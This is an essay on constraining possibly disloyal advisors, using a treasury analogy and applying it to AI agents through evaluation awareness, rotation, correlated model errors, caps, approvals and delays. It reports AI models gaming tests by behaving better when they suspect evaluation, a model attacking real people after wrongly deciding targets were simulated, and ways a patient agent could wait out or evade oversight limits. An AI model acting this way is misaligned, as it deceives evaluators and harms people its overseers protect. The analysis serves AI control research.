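Current AI systems often think about whether they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 2 December, found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

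A model can suspect that it is being tested without being able to tell tests from real work. If it suspected a test in 96% of real tasks as well as 96% of tests, its suspicion would not help it distinguish them, and Chen and colleagues' result would still hold. Its ability to distinguish them depends on the difference between the two rates. Suppose it suspected a test in only 20% of real tasks. A disloyal model could then behave well whenever it was suspicious and risk betrayal only when it was not. It would have been unsuspicious in about two of 50 tests, so the principal would learn roughly as much from all 50 as from two tests that the model did not suspect.

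There is some evidence that suspecting a test affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own reviewers examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. They found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test.

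A small experiment by peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but behaving better when told of a test is what would make a clean test record misleading. The shortcuts were ordinary cheating, and nothing suggests that the model was holding back in order to do something worse later.

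Models also make the opposite mistake and take real situations for simulations. During a cybersecurity test at the AI Security Institute in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulations. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. When a model appears to believe that nothing is real, passing a test is not informative, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour as important evidence.

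### Trusting the advisor's values

An advisor that cares about the treasury's interests for their own sake needs no deterrent. Stealing the reserves would be a loss to it, so G is negative and the deterrence condition holds without a bond. Most good advisors are probably like this, and a principal who treats them as thieves may drive them away. A reader may reasonably ask why a treasury should not simply find an advisor with good values and trust it.

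A clean record may not make the treasury sure enough of an advisor's loyalty to let the advisor move the reserves without a second signature. Suppose that dropping the second signature saves 5 million a year in delays, and that a disloyal advisor would use the chance to steal 1 billion that year. The saving is worth the risk only if the chance of disloyalty is below about 0.5%. If one disloyal advisor in ten is patient, no clean record, however long, can bring that chance below 0.52%. The second signature is therefore worth its cost even though the advisor is almost certainly honest.

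Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its own models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks the model generally to put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present stage of AI development. It does so because training might have left current models with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without Anthropic or the models noticing. An advisor can likewise sincerely say that it is loyal and be wrong, so its sincerity is not proof of loyalty.

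On this view, a well-meaning advisor accepts limits because it knows that the principal cannot tell it apart from a disloyal one, and that it cannot be certain of its own loyalty. As cheema points out, under the constitution Claude is also meant to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did so, its test record would be as good a guide to its conduct as its record in real use. But a disloyal model would also promise to behave consistently, and Fable 5.2's shortcuts suggest that Anthropic's training has not fully achieved this consistency yet.

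An advisor's values can also change. Sobel's advisor is a friend or an enemy throughout, but a real advisor may run up debts, fall out with the minister or receive a new offer. A software company may replace one model with another under the same product name, and the old model's record then provides little evidence about the new one.

The most convincing record would include occasions when the advisor could have betrayed the principal decisively, knew it, and did not. If George Stanley's father had ridden to Richard's aid at Bosworth, Richard would have had good reason to trust him afterwards. But a principal can collect this evidence only by leaving itself open to the betrayal it fears, and if the advisor is disloyal, the principal learns this too late.

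## Deciding whether to rotate advisors

If a treasury cannot tell from a clean record whether its advisor is loyal, it can limit how long each advisor stays. A shorter term also means the advisor has fewer future fees to lose by betraying the treasury, so rotation helps only if it makes betrayal enough harder to offset this weaker incentive to stay loyal.

### Breaking up collusion

A briber and an official have to trust each other to pay and to deliver, which is easier when they expect to deal with each other again. Soon after the German federal government ordered rotation for officials in sensitive posts, Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested whether changing partners weakens that trust.

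Students in Bonn played 30 rounds of a bribery game as either a firm or an official, though their instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round the firm could offer the official up to 9 talers of play money, and an official who accepted received three times the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56, paid the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other players 3. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out.

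In one version, 18 pairs stayed together throughout, while in the other, 54 players drew a new partner every round. Rotation cut the average offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65 and the share of manipulated decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour with rotation.

Standard theory predicts no bribes between players who deal only once, because the official gains nothing by returning the favor. The remaining 14.3% is therefore a warning about decisive betrayals, which may need an accomplice's help only once. Abbink points out that bribes have influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though the same city and committee member don't deal with each other again. The experiment also left out the costs of rotation, and no real office can change partners for every decision.

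Later experiments support rotation's effect on officials more consistently than its effect on bribers. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. As many firms offered bribes with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries more often took the bribe without returning the favour when partners changed. German firms anticipated this and offered bribes less often.

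A treasury can get much of this benefit without replacing its advisor. If it picks the second official at random for each large payment, the advisor cannot know whose signature to buy, and the advisor's future value stays at 40 million.

### What a successor can find

A successor has little reason to hide a predecessor's mistakes. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, show that this mattered at a multinational bank in Argentina. Loan officers rated the credit risk of their own clients every month, and an officer who downgraded a client was partly admitting to having managed the loan badly. The bank's policy recommended reassigning clients to a different officer after three years.

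By the end of an officer's second year with a client, the ratings had become almost useless. Clients with the second-best rating were no more likely to default than those with the best, once the researchers allowed for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a successor was likely to take over, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Officers had good reason to report bad news themselves, because it did two to four times as much damage to their careers if a successor exposed it. The threat of a successor was enough to improve the ratings, since they improved even where the officer ended up keeping the client.

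The threat of rotation worked partly because all but one of the officers stayed at the bank, which could still penalise them. It had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were probably already settled. A successor at the treasury could expose a crooked contract years later, but to prevent a decisive betrayal, the successor would have to spot it while the advisor was still preparing it.

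The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 workplace frauds. About 27% of the victims had job rotation or compulsory leave. Their median loss was $65,000, and they typically found the fraud after 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months for the rest. But all of the report's 18 precautions were associated with lower losses, and organisations that take one precaution probably take others. Surprise audits, which require nobody to change jobs, were associated with a similar difference in median loss, $74,000 compared with $149,000.

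The ACFE report does not separate rotation from compulsory leave, but leave has a big advantage over rotation. If a stand-in does the advisor's work for two weeks a year while the advisor has no access, someone else sees the files and the advisor still has a career to lose. The report lists refusing to take holidays among the warning signs associated with the largest losses, with a median loss of $250,000. The stand-in's payments must still require a second signature, or the leave creates a new opportunity for theft.

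### Less time to prepare

Rulers rotate generals so that none of them has time to build a personal following. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, applies this reasoning to Xi Jinping's removal of General Zhang Youxia, whom observers had considered a close ally. A competent, respected commander becomes dangerous if he stays in a powerful post for long. But the article warns that dismissing powerful officers can provoke an immediate coup.

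The treasury has the same problem if it introduces rotation after its advisor has become powerful. An advisor who expects to stay indefinitely will attempt the 1 billion transfer only if its chance of success exceeds about 4.3%. If the treasury announces that the advisor must leave next month and will earn no more fees, the advisor has only the bond to lose, and the threshold drops to 0.9%. An advisor with a 3% chance of success, previously deterred, now has a reason to attempt the transfer before leaving. The treasury should therefore set the term at the start, or withdraw the advisor's access before announcing the change.

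Evidence that such precautions prevent coups is mixed. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* examines the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and finds that coups became less frequent but rulers' underlying risk remained high. It covers many kinds of precaution, so it cannot isolate the effect of rotating commanders.

### What a fixed term costs

A three-year term reduces the treasury advisor's future value from 40 million to about 5.4 million. The expected penalty falls from 45 million to

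0.9 × (10 + 5.4) = 13.9 million,

and the highest chance of success at which the penalty still deters the transfer becomes

13.9 ÷ (13.9 + 1,000) = 1.4%.

Rotation therefore has to cut the advisor's chance of success by more than two thirds to make up for the weaker penalty. The treasury's earlier estimate of 3%, too low to tempt a permanent advisor, included a 20% chance of getting the second official's signature. If a three-year advisor has less time to win over that official, and the 20% falls to 10%, the chance of success halves to 1.5%. That is still above the new threshold, so an advisor who would have left the reserves alone now gains by trying to take them.

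The threshold also falls during the term, to 1.1% with one payment left and 0.9% after the last payment, when the advisor knows the second official best.

Rotation also makes ordinary fraud harder to deter. A permanent advisor would not profit from the crooked contract worth 20 million, but a rotating advisor would, because the expected loss is only 13.9 million. Even if punishment were certain, that loss would rise only to 15.4 million. To restore the original stake of 50 million, the treasury would need a bond of about 44.6 million.

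A large organisation can avoid most of this loss by moving the advisor to another post with the same pay. The Argentine bank did this when it gave its officers new clients, and several countries require audit firms to change the partner in charge of a client's audit. A treasury with only one well-paid advisory post cannot do the same.

### More people with access

Every new advisor is another chance to pick a disloyal one. If 2% of candidates are disloyal, one advisor who serves for thirty years has a 2% chance of being disloyal. With ten successive three-year advisors, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

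Whether this makes a betrayal more likely depends on how often a disloyal advisor gets a workable opportunity. The table shows the chance that a disloyal advisor gets at least one in thirty years, assuming that loyalty never changes and that opportunities come as often to newcomers as to veterans:

| Yearly chance of an opportunity | One advisor for thirty years | Ten advisors for three years each |
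|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 16.2% |

Rotation makes little difference when opportunities for betrayal are rare. When they are common, the first disloyal advisor soon finds one, and rotation mostly brings that advisor in sooner. But if a betrayal takes more than three years to prepare, a disloyal advisor on a three-year term never gets an opportunity, and rotation removes the danger unless the advisor can pass the plan to a successor.

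Rotation also discards what the treasury has learned about its current advisor. In the earlier example, where one traitor in ten is patient, it would replace an advisor who has a 0.55% chance of being disloyal with a newcomer who has a 5% chance.

### Rotating AI models

Replacing one copy of an AI model with another effectively keeps the same advisor, because both copies have the same trained parameters. If the first would betray the treasury in some situation, the second probably would too. Using ten copies in succession does not raise the chance of disloyalty from 2% to 18%, as using ten independent advisors would, but it also does not bring in a successor who would read the files differently. Erasing the old copy's memory might interrupt a plan, unless the old copy left notes where the next one will read them.

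A model from another provider is a more useful successor, but it may overlook the same things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection. A treasury that switches providers should therefore ask which underlying model it is buying.

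Models' errors also overlap on the kind of work an advisor does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

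Adding more providers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth about as much as

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the maths problems, more than twice the rate that the correlations predicted.

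Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that happens with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Dividing by p gives the chance that a successor accepts a false claim that its predecessor accepted. If p is 20%, the results are:

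| Successor | Correlation (ρ) | Chance of repeating the error |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy that answers identically | 1 | 100% |
| Model from the same family | 0.36 | 49% |
| Model from another family | 0.26 | 41% |
| Fully independent advisor | 0 | 20% |

The two middle correlations come from one of the methods Gorbett and colleagues used to read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity. In their data, switching families helped even less than the table suggests, because error rates also differed. Models accepted the same false claims at a rate of 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second method, the rate was slightly higher across families. Choosing a more accurate successor may therefore matter more than choosing one from a different family.

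All these figures measure honest mistakes, so they don't show whether models from different providers would betray a principal on the same occasion. But a successor that shares its predecessor's blind spots is less likely to notice preparations for a betrayal. Switching providers also gives another company access to the treasury's systems. Having a second provider's model review the first model's files for two weeks a year would provide some of the benefit of compulsory leave, and the treasury could give the second model read-only access.

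### When to rotate

Rotation works best where a betrayal takes years to arrange or depends on a particular partner, and where a successor can judge the work from written records. Awarding contracts usually meets these conditions. Controlling the reserves does not if a new advisor could transfer them in its first month, because rotation then gives more advisors access without making theft harder.

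Poor records can make rotation harmful even when nobody is disloyal. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied an Indian bank that moved its loan officers after about three years. The officers made one-year loans to farmers who kept no accounts, so a bad loan might not come to light until after the officer had left, and the bank could not tell whether the officer or the successor was to blame. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans, and those made in the last month were 22% more likely. Performance was also worse for loans that should have passed to a successor but never did, which suggests that officers had become careless before leaving. They remained careful about what a successor could check, and lent less often to people with a previous default on file.

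A treasury can run the same comparison by sorting its advisors' decisions by month of the term. If results get worse or suspicious payments increase toward the end, the fixed end date is probably doing harm. Lost expertise should show up as delays and repeated mistakes in each newcomer's first months. If every new advisor relies on the same permanent deputy to explain the work, real authority has passed to that deputy, who is not rotated.

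A less predictable end date may help. In the Indian bank, loans that passed to a successor defaulted less often if the original officer had left unexpectedly early, though Bhowal and colleagues treat this as only suggestive. If the treasury ended the advisor's term at random, with a one-in-four chance before each annual payment, the advisor would still collect three payments on average. While it remained in the post, its future value would stay at 5 million and the threshold would stay at about 1.3% instead of falling to 0.9%. This would work only if the treasury removed the advisor's access before telling it to leave.

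## Limiting what one decision can do

A treasury that removes an advisor's access before dismissing it does not need to know whether the advisor is loyal. Removing access is a structural limit, meaning a rule or arrangement that restricts what an advisor can do, whatever it wants. Such limits work even against an advisor that no penalty could deter. A designer would usually consider five of them, starting with the strictest:

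| Limit | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the decision | Brings s, the chance of success, close to zero | The principal loses the advisor's speed and skill |
| Cap single and cumulative actions | Lowers G, the gain, and keeps losses small enough for the punisher to survive | Someone else must handle large decisions |
| Require independent approval | Lowers s | Salaries, delays and good proposals wrongly rejected |
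| Impose delays and keep actions reversible | Lowers s and gives the punisher time to act | Slow responses in an emergency |
| Keep a second source of information | Lowers s when the betrayal depends on a lie | Another advisor to pay and to trust |

### Bounds in economic theory

Economists have mostly studied such limits for advisors who are biased rather than treacherous, as in Holmström's model with its cap. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal Delegation* shows that it is best to permit an unbroken range of decisions when the advisor's preferences are similar enough to the principal's.

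The best range of permitted decisions can also have a gap. Ball and Gao find that when information takes effort or money to gather, the principal should forbid the decision the advisor would favour before investigating, along with decisions close to it. An advisor who would have recommended 50 million out of habit then has to find out whether the right figure is higher or lower. The rule forbids 50 million even when it turns out to be best for both sides.

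These results assume that the principal knows the advisor's bias. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) looks for the rules that do best against the worst preferences an advisor might have. Under these rules, every type of advisor behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences. They can be as simple as asking the advisor to rank cases, giving it a fixed budget, or setting quotas.

A fixed budget shows how this works. Suppose an advisor divides money among n departments and wants to give each of them b million more than it needs. The treasury doesn't know b, but it fixes the total at K. If the advisor's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the difference between what each department gets and what the advisor wants for it, the advisor does best to give department i

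aᵢ = xᵢ + (K − X) ÷ n,

where xᵢ is what that department needs and X is the sum of all the needs. The bias b has dropped out, because nobody can give every department extra money once the total is fixed. If three departments need 20, 30 and 40 million and the total is 90 million, each gets exactly what it needs, whether the advisor wanted 10 million extra for each or 50.

Frankel's result requires advisors of every type to agree with the principal about which cases deserve more. An advisor whose brother runs one of the departments would send the money to that department. The budget then limits the damage to 90 million but does not prevent it.

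*Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a condition that a cautious designer could aim for. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so that only average performance over a long period counts. In such a situation, AI systems cannot seize resources or corrupt their own training before people have time to correct them.

In the formal version, the system makes T decisions, and any one of them can change the expected outcome by at most ρ if all later decisions are good. The system makes k decisions before its trainers can learn from one and correct it. The aim is to come within roughly ρk√T of what a well-aligned system would achieve. This guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before correction, is small compared with everything at stake, so it is worthless if one decision could lose everything.

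For a treasury, ρk is simple to estimate. If the advisor can make 20 payments a day of up to 1 million each, and someone reviews them every five days, the advisor can take 100 million before anyone notices. Reviewing the payments twice as often would halve that amount, as would halving the payment limit.

The √T part of the formula comes from the mathematics of training. Christiano notes that the proof covers only simple learning problems, though he expects something similar to hold for neural networks. He also warns that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a situation can get worse through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

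### Withholding the decision

The treasury could let its advisor recommend where to place the reserves but give it no means of moving them. The advisor then can't make the transfer itself, but it still has real authority if the minister signs whatever it recommends.

Launching nuclear weapons is perhaps the clearest example of a decision that a government has reserved for people. In the United States, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 set the first policy on AI in nuclear command, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision. The text in ETO Agora, an archive of AI legislation, says that using AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

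That wording is a statement of policy. A bill from March 2026 would go further by prohibiting the military from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would leave the launch decision solely with the president. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), a summary from Senator Slotkin's office, argues that some command decisions are too consequential for machines, however good the machines are at making them.

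Neither measure keeps AI out of the information that reaches the president. Encode describes Section 1638 as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches with semi-automated technology, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. But a president with only minutes to respond has little chance to check a warning, so a system that produced a false one could have considerable real authority over the launch. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that countries were already adding AI to nuclear systems without the frameworks needed to manage the consequences, and called for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

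### Capping the amount

If the treasury needs the advisor's help to make payments, it can limit their size. A cap of 45 million restores ordinary deterrence, because the most the advisor can steal no longer exceeds the expected penalty. The government would also survive a loss of that size and could still impose the penalty. The treasury should set the cap somewhat lower, since at exactly 45 million the advisor would lose nothing on average by trying to steal.

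A cap on each payment is not enough, because 22 payments of 45 million come to 990 million. The treasury also needs a cap on total payments over a period at least as long as a theft would take to discover. If that is three months, the advisor should control no more than 45 million in any three-month period. This limit should also cover everyone acting for the advisor. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that an AI agent passing on part of a task should hand over only the permissions that part requires. Unless the agents also share one total cap, an agent could pass its full cap to ten others and control ten times as much.

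The cap also has to fall when the advisor has less to lose. For an advisor on a three-year term, it would start at 13.9 million and drop to 9 million after the last payment, when only the bond remains.

Payment caps do not limit betrayals that involve no payments, such as tipping off the currency trader about a devaluation. To limit what the advisor could gain from a tip-off, the treasury would have to restrict what the advisor knows, for instance by telling it about the devaluation only an hour before the announcement. The treasury would then have to plan the devaluation without the advisor's help.

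How much a cap restricts the advisor depends on how many decisions exceed it. If only 12 of the year's 2,000 payments are above 45 million, the advisor can still handle more than 99% of them, although those 12 may account for most of the money.

### Requiring independent approval

For the largest payments, the treasury can let the advisor make proposals and require somebody else to approve them. Suppose the 1 billion transfer would succeed 90% of the time if the advisor could make it alone, and that an approver lets through 5% of bad proposals. One approver reduces the chance of success to 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, just short of the target, because the advisor's stake deters the transfer only up to about 4.3%. A second approver who is equally good and judges independently reduces it to about 0.2%. The table gives the advisor's expected gain and penalty in millions:

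| Approvers | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 900 | 4.5 |
| One | 4.5% | 45 | 43 |
| Two | 0.2% | 2.3 | 44.9 |

The second approver also makes deterrence depend much less on punishing failed attempts, which matters because a rejected proposal may look like an honest mistake. With one approver, the chance of punishment after a failed attempt would have to be at least 94% to deter the advisor. With two, a 5% chance is enough.

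These figures hold only if approvers really check and wrongly approve just 5% of the proposals a clever advisor would choose to submit. If an advisor could submit 20 versions of the same transfer without consequences, and each had an independent 5% chance of approval, at least one would get past a single approver 64% of the time. Approvers should therefore see which proposals others have already rejected.

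Approvers who tend to make the same mistakes are less useful, but still worth having. If two approvers' errors had a correlation of 0.39, like those of the language models in Kohli's panel, a betrayal would have about a 1.9% chance of success. That is eight times the figure for independent approvers but still low enough for deterrence to work.

Collusion is more dangerous. If the advisor split the billion equally with both approvers, and each of the three had 50 million to lose, the penalties would deter them as long as their chance of success was no higher than 12%, instead of 4.3%. But with both approvers in the plot, that chance would be 90% again.

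Even honest approvers have a cost besides their salaries. If each wrongly rejects 3% of good proposals, two of them reject about 6%.

The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons is the best-known system of this kind. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone works on a weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a land-based missile, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

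The United States has never had an unauthorised nuclear launch, but attempts are so rare that it is impossible to tell from this record how much the two-person rule contributed. The rule also does not apply to the president's own decision. Launch crews check only that an order is genuine, so the rule would not stop a launch the president ordered because of a false warning.

### Dividing armed force

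Coups are much more common than attempts to steal a nuclear weapon, so they provide better evidence about dividing power. Many rulers set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias to counterbalance the regular army. According to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, these forces report to the regime outside the military chain of command and have access to the places plotters need to seize.

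De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who did this, but these rulers did not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt the following year. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, describes collecting data for a book on the subject from more than 2,200 sources, covering security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

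Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Of the sixteen attempts De Bruin studied in detail, twelve failed and four succeeded. In these cases, the extra forces mattered more because some of their members resisted than because they made plotting harder. Those members had reason to resist, since a new regime might disband their forces. A treasury could apply this by choosing approvers who would lose their positions if the government fell.

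Three things could explain why a lower chance of success did not discourage plotters. The new forces may have caused resentment in the army and so given officers a new motive for a coup. Rulers may also create such forces when they already expect a coup, and The Strategy Bridge reports that De Bruin could not rule this out statistically. The third possibility follows from the deterrence condition. If the prize is so large that only a chance of success below 5% would deter plotters, reducing that chance from 50% to 30% saves some rulers without preventing any attempts.

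The risk seems to depend on the kind of force. The risk of a coup attempt rose after governments created new militias and intelligence services, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Armed forces outside the army also made an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another attempt in 1965 led to civil war.

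Other studies disagree about whether counterbalancing deters coup attempts. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers the world from 1961 to 2000, concluded that it was effective. But according to a later review in *Coup proofing latent concept and measurement*, Powell found no significant relationship between the number of ground combat organisations and coup attempts or their outcomes, though countries with paramilitary forces had fewer attempts, and fewer of those succeeded. Overall, the evidence that dividing armed force makes coups less likely to succeed is better than the evidence that it discourages people from trying.

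### Delays and reversible actions

A waiting period helps if someone uses it to look for problems. Let h be the chance each day that somebody notices a fraudulent transfer and stops it. After a delay of n days, the chance of success is

s = 0.9 × (1 − h)ⁿ.

If h is 20%, a delay of 14 days reduces s to 4.0%, below the threshold. If h is 50%, five days are enough. If nobody is looking, h is zero and the delay only postpones the theft. During the delay the government still has its money, courts and police, so it can punish an advisor it catches.

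A treasury can get a similar benefit by making payments reversible. It could hold large transfers at the central bank for two weeks before releasing them abroad, and cancel them during that time if needed. Tomašev and colleagues likewise distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it or deleting a database. In their framework, a reversible task that fails may be reassigned automatically, but when an important, irreversible task fails, the work must stop or a person must be brought in.

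A two-week delay is a problem in an emergency, because a government defending its currency cannot wait that long to spend its reserves. But if the rules let the advisor skip the delay in a crisis, a disloyal advisor has a reason to invent or cause one. A safer exception would let the advisor freeze payments immediately but not send them. The freeze would also need a time limit, since stopping the government from paying its debts could do serious harm.

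### A second source of information

Approvers and delays do not help much if everyone relies on the advisor for the facts. If the advisor falsely tells the minister that the bank holding the reserves is about to fail and that the money must move tonight, honest approvers might agree to the transfer. A second advisor with its own information about the bank could expose the lie. If it did so 80% of the time, a plan that would otherwise succeed 90% of the time would succeed only 18% of the time. Adding one approver with a 5% error rate would then reduce the chance to 0.9%, provided the approver did not rely entirely on the second advisor.

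A second advisor can help even if biased. Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb (2021), in *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, model a principal who cannot do a task and must delegate it to one of two biased, imperfectly informed experts. The experts exaggerate their biases, but a second one can still benefit the principal, even if that expert is at least as biased as the first. The principal also does better when the two have equal biases than when they have opposite ones. This result counts against the common practice of hearing one advocate from each side, at least when the principal has to hand the whole task to one of them.

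A second source of financial information also makes it easier to dismiss the advisor, because a treasury that understands its finances only through one person may hesitate to punish that person for anything. The second source adds another salary and another person who might betray the treasury, although someone who only reads the accounts cannot move the money.

### Loosening the limits as trust grows

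All these limits are burdensome, and it seems wasteful to apply them equally to a newcomer and to an advisor with years of good work. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority for AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Agents that have earned little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention.

There is a strong case for checking proven advisors less often in ordinary work. If a treasury makes 10,000 payments a year and each check costs 2,000, checking them all costs 20 million. Checking only one in ten payments from a proven advisor saves 18 million. The remaining checks may also improve, since Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. An agent with a valuable reputation also has a reason to behave well, since it could lose that reputation.

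Suppose the treasury starts with a cap of 45 million and doubles it after every clean year. After five years the cap is 1,440 million, enough to cover the entire reserves, while the advisor still has only 50 million to lose. If the treasury has also dropped the approvers, the transfer's chance of success is back to 90%, and deterring it would take a stake of 10,000 million. As with starting small, a disloyal advisor only has to wait for the scheme to remove the limits that would have stopped the transfer.

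Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and they suggest separate credentials for particular skills and scores for how an agent works. These would measure competence better, but an agent planning one large betrayal could earn them all honestly. They also propose automatic circuit breakers, which cancel an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. This should help against repeated fraud, but the first suspicious act in a decisive betrayal may be the transfer itself.

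The framework has other safeguards that do not depend on reputation. In fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, agents would get access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a person approved it. Competing agents might skip expensive checks, so Tomašev and colleagues also want compulsory verification for some kinds of task, including financial transactions. A treasury that followed this advice would keep checking large transfers however well the advisor had performed. It would have to state that these minimum checks override the freedom that a high reputation earns.

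Reputation can still justify some extra authority. A sensible rule would let the cap rise no higher than the expected penalty, q(B + V). If the advisor's good record led the treasury to double its fee to 4 million a year, V would be 80 million and the cap could rise to 0.9 × (10 + 80) = 81 million, but no plausible fee would raise it to 1 billion. The treasury could also do fewer spot checks on the advisor's payments below the cap.

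### What limits cost when the advisor is good

Most advisors are loyal, so these limits usually restrict someone who would have done no harm. The loss is greatest with a brilliant advisor, whose best proposals may be the ones that approvers cannot understand. If approvers reject those proposals, the treasury pays for exceptional advice but gets ordinary decisions. The advisor may also stop putting effort into proposals that approvers are likely to reject.

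One reply is that the treasury can leave most of the advisor's work unrestricted. It can take advice on every subject, let the advisor make small payments freely, and apply the strictest limits only to the few actions that could be decisive. The advisor can still recommend those actions and explain why. If it cannot persuade two competent people to move the entire reserves, it may still be right, but the treasury has no safe way of knowing this.

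How much a principal should spend on these limits depends on what it could lose. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the advisor is disloyal and will attempt the transfer this year. If approvers and delays reduce the transfer's chance of success from 90% to 0.2%, they lower the chance of disaster this year by about 0.45 percentage points. At 20 million a year, they are worth the money only if the disaster would cost more than about 4.5 billion. The reserves are worth 1 billion, so whether to spend that much depends on how much the country values keeping its government. A company that could survive the same 1 billion loss and sue to recover it should spend at most about 4.5 million a year on such limits.

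In some work, the limits would remove most of the advisor's value. A system that trades currencies in milliseconds cannot wait for two people to approve each trade. The principal can still cap the system's total position so that no sequence of trades could ruin the principal before someone switches the system off. If even a cap is impossible, the principal must either give up the advisor's help or accept a risk that no bond or fee can remove.

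## Checking that the limits hold in use

Limits on an advisor can weaken in daily use while the written rules stay the same, so a principal has to check from time to time how much authority the advisor really has.

### Why "it only advises" is not a limit

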